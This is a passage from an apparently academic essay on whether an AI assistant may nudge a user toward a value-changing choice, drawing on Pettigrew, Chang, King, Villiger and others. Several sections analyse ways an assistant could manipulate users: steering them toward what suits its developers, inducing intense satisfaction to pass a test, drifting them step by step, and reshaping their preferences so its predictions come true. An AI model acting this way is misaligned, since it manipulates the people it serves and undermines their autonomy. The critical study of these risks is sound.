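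An assistant acts on someone else's behalf, as parents do. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines what parents may do to children on the grounds that the children will be glad later. One of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns reportedly told a television audience in Paris that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father could have predicted this gratitude, it did not entitle him to break them. John Rawls described a related case, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs, and she later approves. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but he then needs to give a reason for her to be glad other than the treatment itself.

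Howard nevertheless thinks that Rawls dismisses such approval too quickly. Piano lessons also help produce the love of music that makes a grown child grateful for them. All our values have causes, and people can have good reasons for values that someone else caused them to have. Howard proposes asking how the person would feel under each option. If she would reasonably be glad of the lessons and would reasonably have regretted going without them, that supports giving them to her. The same test does not support the clown's father in breaking his son's legs, because the son would also have been glad to keep them intact. His gladness at having intact legs would be easier to trust, since a boy with broken legs has fewer lives open to him and may simply make the best of it.

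### Glad either way

Comparing the options often produces a tie. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever option they choose. The trainee, for example, might be equally content as a nurse or a barrister. Howard reaches a similar result for parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have cochlear implants, since the child may well grow up glad of either decision.

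When the later self would approve of either choice, one of them may still be a mistake. The fourteen-year-old can expect to be glad of her child whether she has one now or waits until her twenties, but Harman still thinks it would be unreasonable for her to have a baby now. Howard says that the parents in the implant case must go on deliberating on other grounds. The test may even do harm when an assistant uses it, because if the trainee would approve of either career, it lets the assistant steer her into whichever one is better for its developers.

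Harman rejects the idea of choosing the life a person would be gladder about, which the assistant might otherwise use when the trainee would be glad of either life. Harman's example is a woman who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, and the woman knows she shouldn't have one. But she would be more intensely glad of the child than of having been prudent, because love is a stronger feeling. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria, which concern how well people's lives go, may settle such ties, though they see serious questions about whether such different goods can be compared. If someone else has to make that comparison for the trainee, her later self is no longer the judge, and the test loses much of its appeal.

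Regret can be just as hard to avoid. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the book achieves, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards won't change, and she will wish she had. An assistant would fail the test whether it encouraged her or talked her out of it.

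### Asking before and after

One amendment is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This rules out the nudge in Happy Parent, since she would have objected beforehand, and it would protect Bob, who would also have objected.

Requiring approval both before and after a change may also rule out too much. In his 2021 paper, Pettigrew asks when people must endorse their values to count as autonomous. If they need to endorse them only while they hold them, an addict may qualify, but if they must endorse them beforehand, many people changed by parenthood or illness will not. An assistant that needed approval at both times could rarely help people toward lives they could appreciate only after living them.

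In other cases the amended test is too permissive. Pettigrew shows this with Unhappy Parent, again using illustrative values:

| Point of view | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

She ranks parenthood higher at both times, so she would approve of the nudge both before and after. But if she adopts, she will value her life at only 12. If she doesn't, she will value it at 120 and slightly regret missing parenthood, which she will value at 128. Pettigrew concludes that she has no good reason to adopt and that it would be wrong to nudge her into it. The amended test fails because it is based only on which life she ranks higher at each time, and leaves out how much adopting would lower the value she gives to both.

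### Counting all of a person's selves

Pettigrew's repair keeps the two questions but changes what the person consults when she answers them. He thinks of a person as a series of selves who may value different things. Whichever self is making a decision makes it on behalf of them all, much as a state chooses for citizens who disagree. The value that one self puts on a whole possible life is a local utility. The person should decide by her global utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones. With one present self and one later self, and a weight w for the present self, the calculation is

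global utility of a life = w × value to the present self + (1 − w) × value to the later self

In the formula, the later score for each life comes from the self who would exist in that life. The woman who stayed child-free scores the child-free life, and the woman who adopted scores life as a parent.

In his worked examples, Pettigrew gives the present self three quarters of the weight. In Happy Parent, life as a parent scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. The child-free life scores 12, because both selves in it value it at 12. In Unhappy Parent, life as a parent scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, and the child-free life scores 120. So before the choice, the first woman's global utilities favour adopting and the second woman's do not. Other weights give these results:

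| Weight on the present self | Happy Parent: adopting (child-free = 12) | Unhappy Parent: adopting (child-free = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 70 |
| 75% | 38 | 99 |
| 90% | 20 | 116.4 |
| 95% | 14 | 122.2 |
| 97% | 11.6 | 124.5 |
| 100% | 8 | 128 |

At 95 percent, adopting scores higher even in Unhappy Parent. But the test also applies after the adoption, when her present self is the disappointed parent. If she then gives that self three quarters of the weight, life as a parent scores 41 against 120, and the nudge fails. In Happy Parent, the same weights give 98 against 12 after the adoption, so that nudge passes at both times.

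The repaired test therefore gives the answer Pettigrew wanted in Unhappy Parent, but the nudge passes in Happy Parent, the case that made the original test look wrong. He accepts this and concludes that a government may sometimes nudge people into choices that will change their values, although it will seldom know enough to be sure that a nudge passes. With his numbers, the verdict before the choice changes to favor the woman's wish to stay child-free only if she gives her present self more than about 97 percent of the weight.

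This has some merit, since the later self may have to live with the decision for decades. That gives the woman a good reason to take her later self seriously when she makes up her own mind, but it is less clear that it entitles someone else to steer her. The calculation also leaves out how the government got her to adopt, because it compares only the two lives. She could count the blackmail against that life, but in Happy Parent it would have to lower the score by more than 26 points to change the verdict beforehand.

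### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew answers that the person sets the weights herself, within limits. She must give some weight to every self, except one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from, or to future selves whom the decision will affect most. She can also give less weight to a self in whom she doesn't recognise herself.

Anyone who wants to nudge her then has to find out her weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what she says and her past choices, and at what other people say and choose. If, before adopting, she says she doesn't recognise herself in the parent she would become, that is good evidence that she gives that parent very little weight. An assistant with access to the trainee's email and calendar might have more evidence of this kind than any government. If she has not set her weights, Pettigrew requires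 strong evidence of how she would set them, which makes the test depend on what she would choose on reflection.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that on Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Burri discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he'll want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says he should commit the money, because he is psychologically closer to his present self, with whom he shares more memories and values. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her retired self, whose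 values are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory also allows this.

For someone making her own decision, this flexibility is a modest drawback, and Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much better guidance. It matters more in a test of what others may do to her, because a company that wants to steer its users could choose weights under which the steering passes. Pettigrew can reply that the weights must be the user's own, but the company would still estimate them.

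Her weights may also change when her values do, which seems to bring the original problem back. Pettigrew replies that people who choose on behalf of others must consider what those others value, but not what weights they would assign if they were the ones choosing. He argues that the same holds between a person's selves. This helps her decide before the adoption, but the test also relies on her judgment afterwards, when she may give most of the weight to the parent she has become.

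An assistant might even change the weights before the trainee chooses. If it got her to picture herself on a ward and talk about "when I'm a nurse", she might identify more with that later self and so give it more weight. It could also lead her there in small steps, with each new self close enough to the last to be given substantial weight. This is the drifting that Ullmann-Margalit described, and every step could pass a test applied to one step at a time.

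### The pull of intense satisfaction

Pettigrew does not discuss AI assistants, but his formula seems to have a troubling implication for them. In Happy Parent, the adoption wins beforehand mainly because the later self values parenthood so highly. If she values it at X, and the other numbers stay the same, adopting scores higher once her share of the weight is more than

4 / (X − 8)

At X = 20, her later self needs a third of the weight. That falls to about 3 percent at X = 128 and 0.4 percent at X = 1,008. An assistant that could make people intensely satisfied with a new life could therefore justify almost any change to someone who gave her later self even a little weight. If developers trained it to maximise global utility, it would have an incentive to look for whatever produces the strongest attachment. Carroll and colleagues found that adding up a person's scores over time has a similar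 fault, because it can favour an intervention simply because she gives higher scores afterwards.

Pettigrew's limits on the weights offer the trainee some protection. She could refuse to count a later self whose values she found abhorrent, but this would not exclude a nurse who loves her job. She could also give little weight to a self who seemed alien to her, though Pettigrew does not require her to. The more satisfaction the assistant could produce in that self, the smaller the weight would have to be to offset it.

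Developers might instead score every self's preferences on the same scale, with 1 for the life she ranks highest and 0 for the life she ranks lowest. Stronger feelings would then not raise a life's score. In Happy Parent, adopting would score only as much as the later self's share of the weight, and the child-free life would score 1, so the nudge would fail. In Unhappy Parent, every self ranks parenthood first, so adopting would score 1 and staying child-free would score 0. The nudge would pass, although Pettigrew introduced the repair to rule it out. To reject that nudge, the test has to measure how strongly each self values a life, but then an assistant can pass by producing strong feelings.

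Perhaps few real changes multiply the value of a life by sixteen, as the change in Happy Parent does. But an assistant that could try different approaches on millions of users would be well placed to find the ones that raise later satisfaction most.

### The risk of becoming someone else

The repair needs numbers for how much people value each life. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) argues that Pettigrew's way of getting them leaves something out. Pettigrew uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a person's best outcome is worth 10 and her worst is worth 0. To find the value of a third outcome, one looks for a gamble between the best and the worst that she considers as good as getting the third outcome for certain. If that gamble gives her a 75 percent chance of the best outcome, the third outcome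 is worth 7.5.

This assumes that a chance matters only for what it may lead to. Randell thinks that risk is part of what makes some experiences valuable. Mountaineers don't want to break a leg, but a climb that could not go wrong would be a different and lesser experience. Randell gives a similar example of a new teacher whose colleagues have given up on their students. The teacher risks coming to think as they do, and she can be proud if she keeps caring about her students anyway. Other risks, such as the dangers that a parent's child will face, only make an experience worse. In both cases, asking how much someone would value the outcome if it were certain leaves out the risk, and so measures something other than the value of the risky experience.

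Pettigrew's formula can handle the ordinary risk that a choice turns out badly. Suppose the woman in Happy Parent has a one in four chance of valuing parenthood at 0 instead of 128. The expected value to her later self falls to 96, and adopting scores 30 beforehand, which is still more than 12. Randell objects that the 128 and the 0 may already be wrong, because they don't reflect what taking the chance of becoming someone else is worth to her.

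Pettigrew concedes that people's willingness to take risks does not always show how much they want something, but he thinks it is usually a good enough measure. He also suggested to Randell that one could assign a single value to an action and its outcome together, such as reaching a summit by a dangerous route. Randell replies that this still treats it as certain that the climber will overcome the danger, or at least face it. It also puts risk into the description of the outcome, when the method is supposed to keep the two separate.

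Randell shows that the numbers can be wrong, but not how wrong they usually are or in which direction. With Pettigrew's weights, the two lives are 26 points apart in Happy Parent and 21 points apart in Unhappy Parent, so a small error would not change either verdict. A small error could change the verdict in cases where the lives are closer.

An assistant could instead take the numbers from reports by lawyers who have already retrained. Randell warns that someone who relies on such reports may not think about the risks herself, and so may be less prepared for them. If the assistant does the calculation and simply books the open day, the trainee may not consider how nursing could change her until it has already begun to do so.

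## Acting on what a person would choose on reflection

An assistant could also go by what the trainee would conclude if she thought about nursing properly before anyone tried to influence her. It would book the open day if, given a free weekend and accurate information, she would decide that she wanted to be a nurse. This standard lets the assistant help with a goal she hasn't formed yet, which it couldn't do if it served only her present goals. It also disregards any approval that the booking itself produces, because only the conclusion she would reach without the booking counts. But she hasn't done this thinking, so somebody else has to judge what she would conclude.

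### Which unset ends others may serve

Pettigrew approaches the question through a disagreement among paternalists, who think governments may sometimes step in to improve people's lives. Ends paternalists would steer people toward goals the government considers better than their own. Means paternalists, who include most defenders of nudging, would only help people reach their own goals more effectively. Someone with no goal on the matter is a problem for means paternalists, and Pettigrew describes three positions they could take.

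| Ends that others may serve | Condition for steering someone | When the assistant could steer the trainee toward nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ends | She already has the end. | Only if she has already decided to become a nurse |
| Unset but determined ends | She has no end yet, but would set this one if she had the chance. | If she would choose nursing after thinking about it |
| Unset and undetermined ends | She has no end yet. | Even if she would not have chosen nursing, or nothing settles what she would have chosen |

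Many people have no settled view of what they want. For example, many employees have never considered how much they care about their retired selves, so even an ordinary pension nudge may influence someone who has no preference for it to help satisfy.

Pettigrew tests the most permissive position against the case of the woman in Happy Parent. Suppose she hasn't decided how much weight to give the parent she would become, but if she did decide, her decision would favour staying child-free. The government nudges her into adopting anyway. Pettigrew thinks the nudge is wrong, and considers whether that is because she is no longer the author of her own ends. He finds that explanation weak, because families, friends and the media help to shape everyone's ends. Many liberals therefore require only that people endorse their ends when they reflect on them and on how they acquired them, and the woman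 will endorse parenthood. He thinks instead that the nudge is wrong because a government, or anyone else with great power over her life, should not shape what she wants.

He doesn't think this objection applies to ends that are unset but determined. If a government may steer people only toward ends they would have set for themselves, it can't impose ends of its own choosing on them. He therefore allows nudges toward such ends, provided there is strong evidence of what the person would decide.

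Pettigrew's example involves a woman who would have decided the other way, so it is most persuasive against nudges that override the answer a person would have given. If the trainee's goal is open, there is no such answer to override. The worry about power still applies, because the assistant's developers would be settling the question for her and many other users. On his view, it therefore matters a great deal whether her goal is unset or open, and the assistant can't tell which it is from forty articles.

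One objection, which some people would raise even if her goal were not yet set, is that predicting her choice from statistics treats it as unfree. Pettigrew replies, as in his example of pleasure and pain, that a regularity shows what people tend to choose but not why they choose it.

Another objection is that the goal would be inauthentic. The trainee might have chosen nursing after a weekend's thought because she wants to look after people, whereas the assistant might lead her to it by putting a nursing course at the top of a list. Pettigrew replies that any nudged decision has the same defect, such as choosing a salad because it came first on the menu. He leaves open whether we should accept this defect in goals as we do in decisions.

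One reason to be stricter about ends is that an end has to guide later choices, partly through the reasons behind it. Someone who picks the salad for a poor reason still gets the benefit of eating it. But if the trainee went into nursing because of a list, she may be in the right career and still not know how to answer when the hospital offers her a better-paid job managing budgets. She would have some idea if she had gone into nursing to look after people. The assistant could explain why it expected her to choose nursing, but she might then adopt its reason without looking for her own.

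### Inferring aims from people who look similar

*Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition* (King, 2019) raises a different objection to statistical evidence. King imagines Celina, a new student who has applied for a campus job and could be assigned to sell university merchandise, monitor car parks or do clerical work for philosophers. In one version, she is travelling when the letter arrives, so her parents choose for her. They pick the sales job because they know she thrives on new things and dislikes having to be assertive. In another, an administrator assigns the job from her file. He believes most women are not assertive enough for parking, and he decides from her photograph that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention at events.

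Both choices match the one Celina would have made herself, but the administrator's seems objectionable. King thinks the problem goes beyond whether the administrator's generalisations are accurate. The administrator used a generalisation about other people to settle a question that called for some knowledge of Celina. King calls an inference about someone's aims presumptuous if it rests mainly on the person having some characteristic and most people with that characteristic having the aim.

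The same facts can support either kind of inference. Sara has bought a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. A shop might predict that she will visit an outdoor pool because most women of her age and income who buy these things do so. Or it might consider what she could be planning and notice that only a trip to a pool would explain the shampoo. King concedes that the first inference may be more reliable, but only the second involves trying to understand her as someone with reasons for what she does.

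By this definition, the evidence Pettigrew has in mind is presumptuous, because it consists of a person's features and what nearly everyone with those features concludes. His comparison with predicting that a stranger will choose pleasure over pain doesn't quite answer King, because we understand why people want pleasure and would make that prediction without statistics. By contrast, an assistant might expect the trainee to choose nursing because 95 percent of lawyers with similar browsing histories had done so, without knowing why they did.

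King grants that presumptuousness is a fairly minor matter in everyday life. It becomes more serious when a system is presumptuous about aims that are still vague. King describes someone who feels like doing something outdoors one Saturday. A friend suggests water skiing, and he agrees and gets excited. Half an hour later the friend suggests a hike instead, and he is disappointed, although he would have gladly accepted the hike if the friend had suggested it first. The first suggestion was more specific than anything he wanted at the time, and accepting it made his aim more specific too.

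A recommender system wouldn't detect its mistake in a case like this. The user accepts the suggestion because it satisfies her general aim, so the system records a correct prediction. People also tend to keep specific aims once they adopt them. If the system chose the suggestion based on what similar users wanted, the user ends up more like them, which King calls an inducement of conformity. King proposes this mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is.

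The trainee may only want work that involves looking after people. Nursing would meet that aim, but so might midwifery, teaching or legal aid. If the assistant suggests nursing because most lawyers like her who left the profession became nurses, she may take it up happily, and the assistant will record its guess as correct. A list of several careers would represent her aim better, as King notes, although people without firm preferences tend to favour whichever option comes first.

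King doesn't think people should have to specify their aims alone. Advice from those who know us well is among the most valuable help we get, and Celina's parents could properly have suggested a job she had never considered. In 2019 King thought the kind of reasoning her parents would use might be hard to automate. Assistants can now read years of someone's email and give a sensible account of what she seems to be after, so King's doubt applies less to them than to a system that only matches customers with similar customers. But giving a sensible account of her aims doesn't prove that the assistant reached its guess by reasoning about them.

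### Whether there is an answer to find

Both kinds of inference assume that the trainee would reach a particular conclusion. Economists and philosophers have debated a similar assumption about "true preferences", the ones a person would have if she made no errors of reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts that the idea makes sense when someone has a false belief. Gertrude drinks the wine in *Hamlet* because she doesn't know it is poisoned, and we don't need a theory to tell that she would have preferred not to drink it.

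Other cases are harder. Hausman describes a friend, nearly diabetic, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in it and what it might do to her. To say that she truly preferred to abstain, one has to favour how she ranked the options the next morning over how she ranked them that evening. Hausman agrees with the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that this amounts to assuming that a perfectly rational agent is hidden inside her.

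The supposition conflicts with evidence that people often construct preferences only when they have to choose. A longtime vegetarian looking at unfamiliar dishes on a Chinese menu may make up her ranking on the spot, and Hausman thinks a different font might have changed it. Economists who try to purify such a ranking are inventing preferences she never had.

Hausman would justify nudges with rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse. Such rules are enough for a cafeteria, but there is no comparable rule about whether trainee lawyers should become nurses. Sometimes a nudge helps create the preference by which people judge it. For these cases, Sunstein (2024) suggests finding out what informed people usually select when they make an active choice, instead of investigating welfare directly. This is close to Pettigrew's standard,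 and it also relies on what other people do.

True preferences also have defenders. *What I Really, Really Want* (Engelen and Ivanković 2025) argues that some of a person's existing preferences have a special status and that anyone who nudges her should try to discover them. Their blog post about the article gives the example of someone committed to a career in a girl band but too sluggish to practise. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) argues that one can make sense of purified preferences without a hidden agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. These defences work best for people who already have commitments, like the would-be singer, and the trainee may not have any.

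Pettigrew's standard may not require deep, true preferences, as long as the trainee would reach the same conclusion by any reasonable route. Hausman's vegetarian, for example, would be unlikely to order a steak whatever font the menu used. If the trainee would choose nursing whether she first considered the pay or the patients, and whether she was tired or rested, there is a choice to predict. But if these things would change her answer, her goal is open, and there is no single choice she would make on reflection.

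*Moral Change or Noise?* gives some idea of how steady people's answers are when a question is new to them. The researchers asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and the analysis covers the 404 of these who completed at least three of the five planned sessions. Sessions were up to three days apart and contained 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that participants wouldn't remember them.

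On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss would have done so about 34 to 38 percent of the time. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. People who took more features into account or spent longer deciding were also less consistent.

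The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. About 150 participants were relatively unsteady in both their answers and these models, and a similar number were relatively steady in both. When the researchers trained a predictor on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse with time after training. Models newer than GPT-2 would probably do better, but no model can reliably predict both answers if someone answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday and nothing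 in the data explains the change.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. An assistant would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. The study covers only a couple of weeks of quick judgments about strangers, so it doesn't show that the trainee would still waver after thinking carefully about her own life. But a choice between careers involves many trade-offs, and people's answers were least steady on comparisons of that kind.

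### Predicting the value of a life not yet lived

If nursing would be transformative for the trainee, even careful thought may leave her without the information she needs. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can't supply it either, because the relevant data do not exist. Villiger assumes an ideal system that draws correct conclusions from the available data, so the argument would still apply to better models.

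Courts already use systems that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Developers train them on records of earlier prisoners, each marked with whether the person reoffended, and the resulting probability is easy to interpret. To predict how much the trainee would value nursing, developers would need records marked with how much nursing was worth to each person. But utilities have no common scale. One can multiply all of a person's utilities by any positive number *a* and add any number *b* without changing which option is best for her:

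u′ = a × u + b

A reading of 20 degrees tells us little until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can convert between those scales because water freezes and boils at known points on both. Villiger argues that we would likewise need at least two shared reference points to convert one person's utilities into another's, and that there don't seem to be any.

Suppose a former lawyer rates a week of flu at 10, nursing at 70 and a week's holiday at 90. The trainee rates the flu at 0 and the holiday at 20. If the flu were equally bad for both women and the holiday equally good, the former lawyer's 70 for nursing would convert to 15 on the trainee's scale. But one of them may enjoy holidays more, in which case the conversion is wrong.

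Researchers could instead ask people to rate nursing in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger accepts that this is more practical but finds it imprecise. The steps between ratings may not be equal, people may understand the words differently, and how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value to her.

This difficulty seems smaller than Villiger suggests, because the trainee doesn't need to know how much nursing is worth to other people. It would help her a good deal to know which life they prefer, and stretching or shifting the scale used to measure their utilities doesn't change that. Someone who has spent six years in law and six in nursing can say which she prefers, and whether she would still prefer it if it paid a third less. If 450 out of 500 former lawyers like the trainee would accept that pay cut to stay in nursing, the assistant has learned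 something useful without comparing one person's utilities with another's.

Villiger rejects predicting preferences directly, arguing that people facing a transformative choice don't know which option is best, so their behaviour reveals little. That is a good objection to relying on what people chose beforehand, but it has less force against reports from people who have tried both careers.

Such reports have other weaknesses. The 500 chose to retrain, so they may have been better suited to nursing than the trainee is, and lawyers who never left can't say what they missed. Nursing may also have changed what the 500 value, in which case their reports are evidence of what the trainee would prefer after that change, which is the preference the later-self standard uses. To predict what she would conclude now, the assistant should look at lawyers who seriously considered nursing, including those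 who decided against it. Researchers could survey them, so the prediction that Pettigrew requires may be easier to make than the one Villiger rules out. But most of those lawyers decided without knowing what nursing is like, so even if the assistant predicts the trainee's conclusion correctly, she could be mistaken about nursing.

In some transformative choices the missing information can't affect the result. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, describe a woman who is deciding whether to have a child. She gives each consideration a weight, and then scores how far it favours each option:

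| Consideration | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| What her partner wants | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Money | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it would be like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

On the first two considerations, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience of parenthood counted entirely against having a child, the score for not having one would rise only to 0.425. She can therefore rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like. This works whenever one option's lead on the known considerations is greater than the weight of the unknown consideration.

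Reuter and Messerli also ran a series of studies and found that what an outcome would be like often played only a minor part in such decisions. If pay, hours and living near her family mattered enough to the trainee, an assistant could therefore work out which career she would choose, even if she also gave some weight to how fulfilling nursing would be. But the method treats her weights as fixed, and a transformative choice may change them.

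An assistant might try to close the gap with the trainee's own data. Bioethicists have proposed a similar tool that would use the emails and social media posts of patients who can't speak for themselves to predict which treatment they would want. Villiger replies that personal data are no use without a generalisation. For example, a fondness for baby videos predicts how much someone will value parenthood only if people who watch them tend to value it, which is a fact about other people. The generalisation could instead come from the trainee's own past, for example that she usually enjoys whatever she writes about most warmly. But it would then be based on experiences she could already judge, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for one she can't.

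King's distinction would then be one of degree, since even Celina's parents relied on some view of what people who thrive on new things tend to enjoy. But the objection sets a high standard, because nobody, including the trainee, can base a prediction on her own experience of nursing before she has had any. If predictions from her emails proved accurate for people like her, it would be odd for her to ignore them only because they involved a generalisation.

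Villiger then argues that even accurate predictions would not determine the choice, because the trainee would still have to weigh her present values against her later ones, and data cannot settle how she ought to do that. Some developers hope to make a changed future less alien by letting people talk to a simulation of their future selves. Villiger doubts that this would help more than talking to a real person who was once similar to them and has made the change.

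### Making the prediction come true

An assistant can also make its prediction of what a person wants accurate by influencing the person. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, points out that we usually correct an inaccurate prediction by changing the prediction, but we can also change the world to match it. If a climate model predicts more than three degrees of warming, emitting as much carbon as possible would help make it right. Training typically rewards a model for accuracy without restricting how it becomes accurate. Unlike a weather forecast, which can't make it rain, a prediction about what someone wants can change what she wants if she hears it.

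Sharadin is concerned about software that predicts the treatment preferences of incapacitated patients. To illustrate the problem, Sharadin imagines a doctor whose software, Happy Patient, has predicted that a patient prefers radiation. When the patient says he would rather have surgery, the doctor tries to protect the software's accuracy score by showing him statistics on surgical deaths and gruesome photographs. The doctor is clearly wrong to do this, but a model could also change people's preferences to match its predictions without a doctor's involvement. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so a streaming service that wrongly predicts that someone loves war films can make the prediction true by continuing to recommend them.

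Sharadin thinks it is wrong to change people's preferences in order to predict them more accurately. This doesn't rule out every prediction that affects what people want, since merely telling someone that she prefers an option may make her prefer it. A hospital can make sure that its doctors gain nothing from a better accuracy score, but Sharadin knew of no way to make sure that a model trained by machine learning has no such incentive. Sharadin concludes that ethics boards should block research using such models on patients until there is a way.

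The incentive resembles the one Carroll and colleagues describe, except that the reward is for accuracy instead of satisfaction. An assistant could therefore have it even if its developers never trained it to please anyone. They would create this incentive if they trained the assistant to predict what users would choose on reflection, then scored its predictions against what users chose after seeing its suggestions.

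Developers could reduce the problem by having the assistant withhold some of its predictions. Suppose an assistant predicts that each of 1,000 trainee lawyers would choose nursing on reflection. It says nothing about nursing to half of them, and researchers give that half a free weekend and a broad set of information about careers. It shows nursing courses to the other half. If 60 percent of the first half choose nursing, the assistant's predictions were right about 60 percent of the time. If 85 percent of the second half choose it, the extra 25 points come from the difference in treatment, and an assistant scored on the second half would get credit for them. Developers could avoid this by scoring it only on the first half. Even then, if a trainee saw the courses and chose nursing, neither she nor the assistant could tell whether she would have chosen it anyway.

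## Leaving the person to settle the goal, with help

If the trainee's goal is open, the assistant has no conclusion to predict. Some philosophers hold that the goal is then hers to settle. An assistant may offer her information, questions and contacts, but it should not settle the goal for her. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what she will want, but this approach does require an account of what settling a goal involves and which parts of the work someone else can do.

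### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when each option is better in some respects and the chooser has no settled rate for trading those respects against each other. Raskoff, in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, contrasts this with the usual picture, in which someone choosing breakfast knows how much taste she would give up for health, and so prefers oatmeal, prefers pancakes or finds them equally good. The trainee may have no such rate for trading the intellectual interest of law against the chance to look after people.

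Chang uses the small-improvement test to distinguish this condition from indifference. The extra £500 a year for law was an example of the test. If the money doesn't give the trainee a preference, she isn't indifferent.

The test doesn't show why she has no preference. She may not know which career is better for her. If nursing could be worth anything from £5,000 a year less than law to £5,000 a year more, another £500 won't decide the matter. Villiger lists three other explanations that philosophers have given. "Better" may be vague, like "bald", so that borderline cases have no definite answer. The values of the two careers may be impossible to compare. Or the careers may be on a par, which is Chang's view.

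Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. They matter to about the same degree, but in different ways. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the value of pursuing truth. The difference between them doesn't favour either one, but it is large enough that tossing a coin seems wrong.

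An assistant should respond differently depending on whether the trainee lacks information or the careers are on a par. It can look for missing information, but if the careers are on a par, she could know everything about both and still have to decide.

### Committing and drifting

Chang describes two ways to choose when the reasons a person already has don't settle which option is better. The trainee can commit to nursing by putting herself behind some feature of it, such as the daily contact with patients. She then gives herself a new reason, which Chang calls a will-based reason, and nursing becomes the better choice for her. Or she can drift, which means choosing nursing without putting herself behind any feature of it. Ullmann-Margalit used "drifting" differently, for making a big decision through small ones without seeing where they lead. Chang's drifter may know how big the decision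 is and make it all at once.

It may seem mysterious that people can create reasons by an act of will. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) raises this difficulty for Joseph Raz, who has a similar idea and compares taking up a goal to making a promise. A father who promises his son fireworks may have a duty to provide them, even if they were too dangerous to promise. Callard asks why he made the promise. If some earlier commitment explains it, he hasn't created anything new, and if nothing explains it, it was arbitrary. Chang's defenders can reply that the trainee has good reasons for both careers, so she is choosing for a reason whichever she commits to. But they still have to explain how she commits to one rather than the other. Raskoff, who is sympathetic to Chang, admits that how anyone can do this rationally remains a puzzle.

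An assistant that learns from behaviour will have trouble noticing hard choices. Suppose that tennis and football are on a par for someone. If he commits to tennis, he will keep choosing it, as if he had always preferred it. If he drifts into tennis, he may play football next week, as if he were indifferent. Villiger warns that a system could therefore tell people that they prefer one option, or are indifferent, when they could still commit to either. Developers might have the system flag choices in which the values differ in kind, neither option dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. The trainee's forty articles meet the last condition, but to check the others, the assistant would probably have to ask her what she values in each career.

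### What a nudge can take away

People exercise what Raskoff calls formative autonomy when they fill the gaps in their preferences for themselves, by choosing how much each of their values should count or who they want to become. Many of Raskoff's examples are medical, such as choosing between continuing chemotherapy that is unlikely to work and dying comfortably in a hospice. Raskoff argues that a nudge can damage formative autonomy by causing a person to drift or adapt, even though it leaves every option in place.

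If the assistant books the open day and then drafts an application, the trainee may become a nurse because that was easiest. She might then feel that her career had little to do with her. Or she might come to prefer nursing because it has become her life, and be content. Raskoff thinks this second outcome is arguably worse, because the nudger has imposed a preference on her and she has lost the chance to form her own.

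Pettigrew's objection to steering people whose goals are open is about the power of whoever does the steering. Raskoff's objection is instead about authorship, and it would apply to a nudge from a friend.

How much a nudge damages the trainee's formative autonomy depends on what she would have done without it. Many people drift into careers and adapt to them without being nudged. She may have gone into law that way, because she had good grades and the firm recruited at her university. If the assistant says nothing, she may just carry on, so asking her what she likes about the articles could give her more formative autonomy than leaving her alone, as long as the question doesn't suggest an answer. Raskoff also accepts that some nudges that damage formative autonomy may be justified overall.

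### When a reason written by an AI becomes one's own

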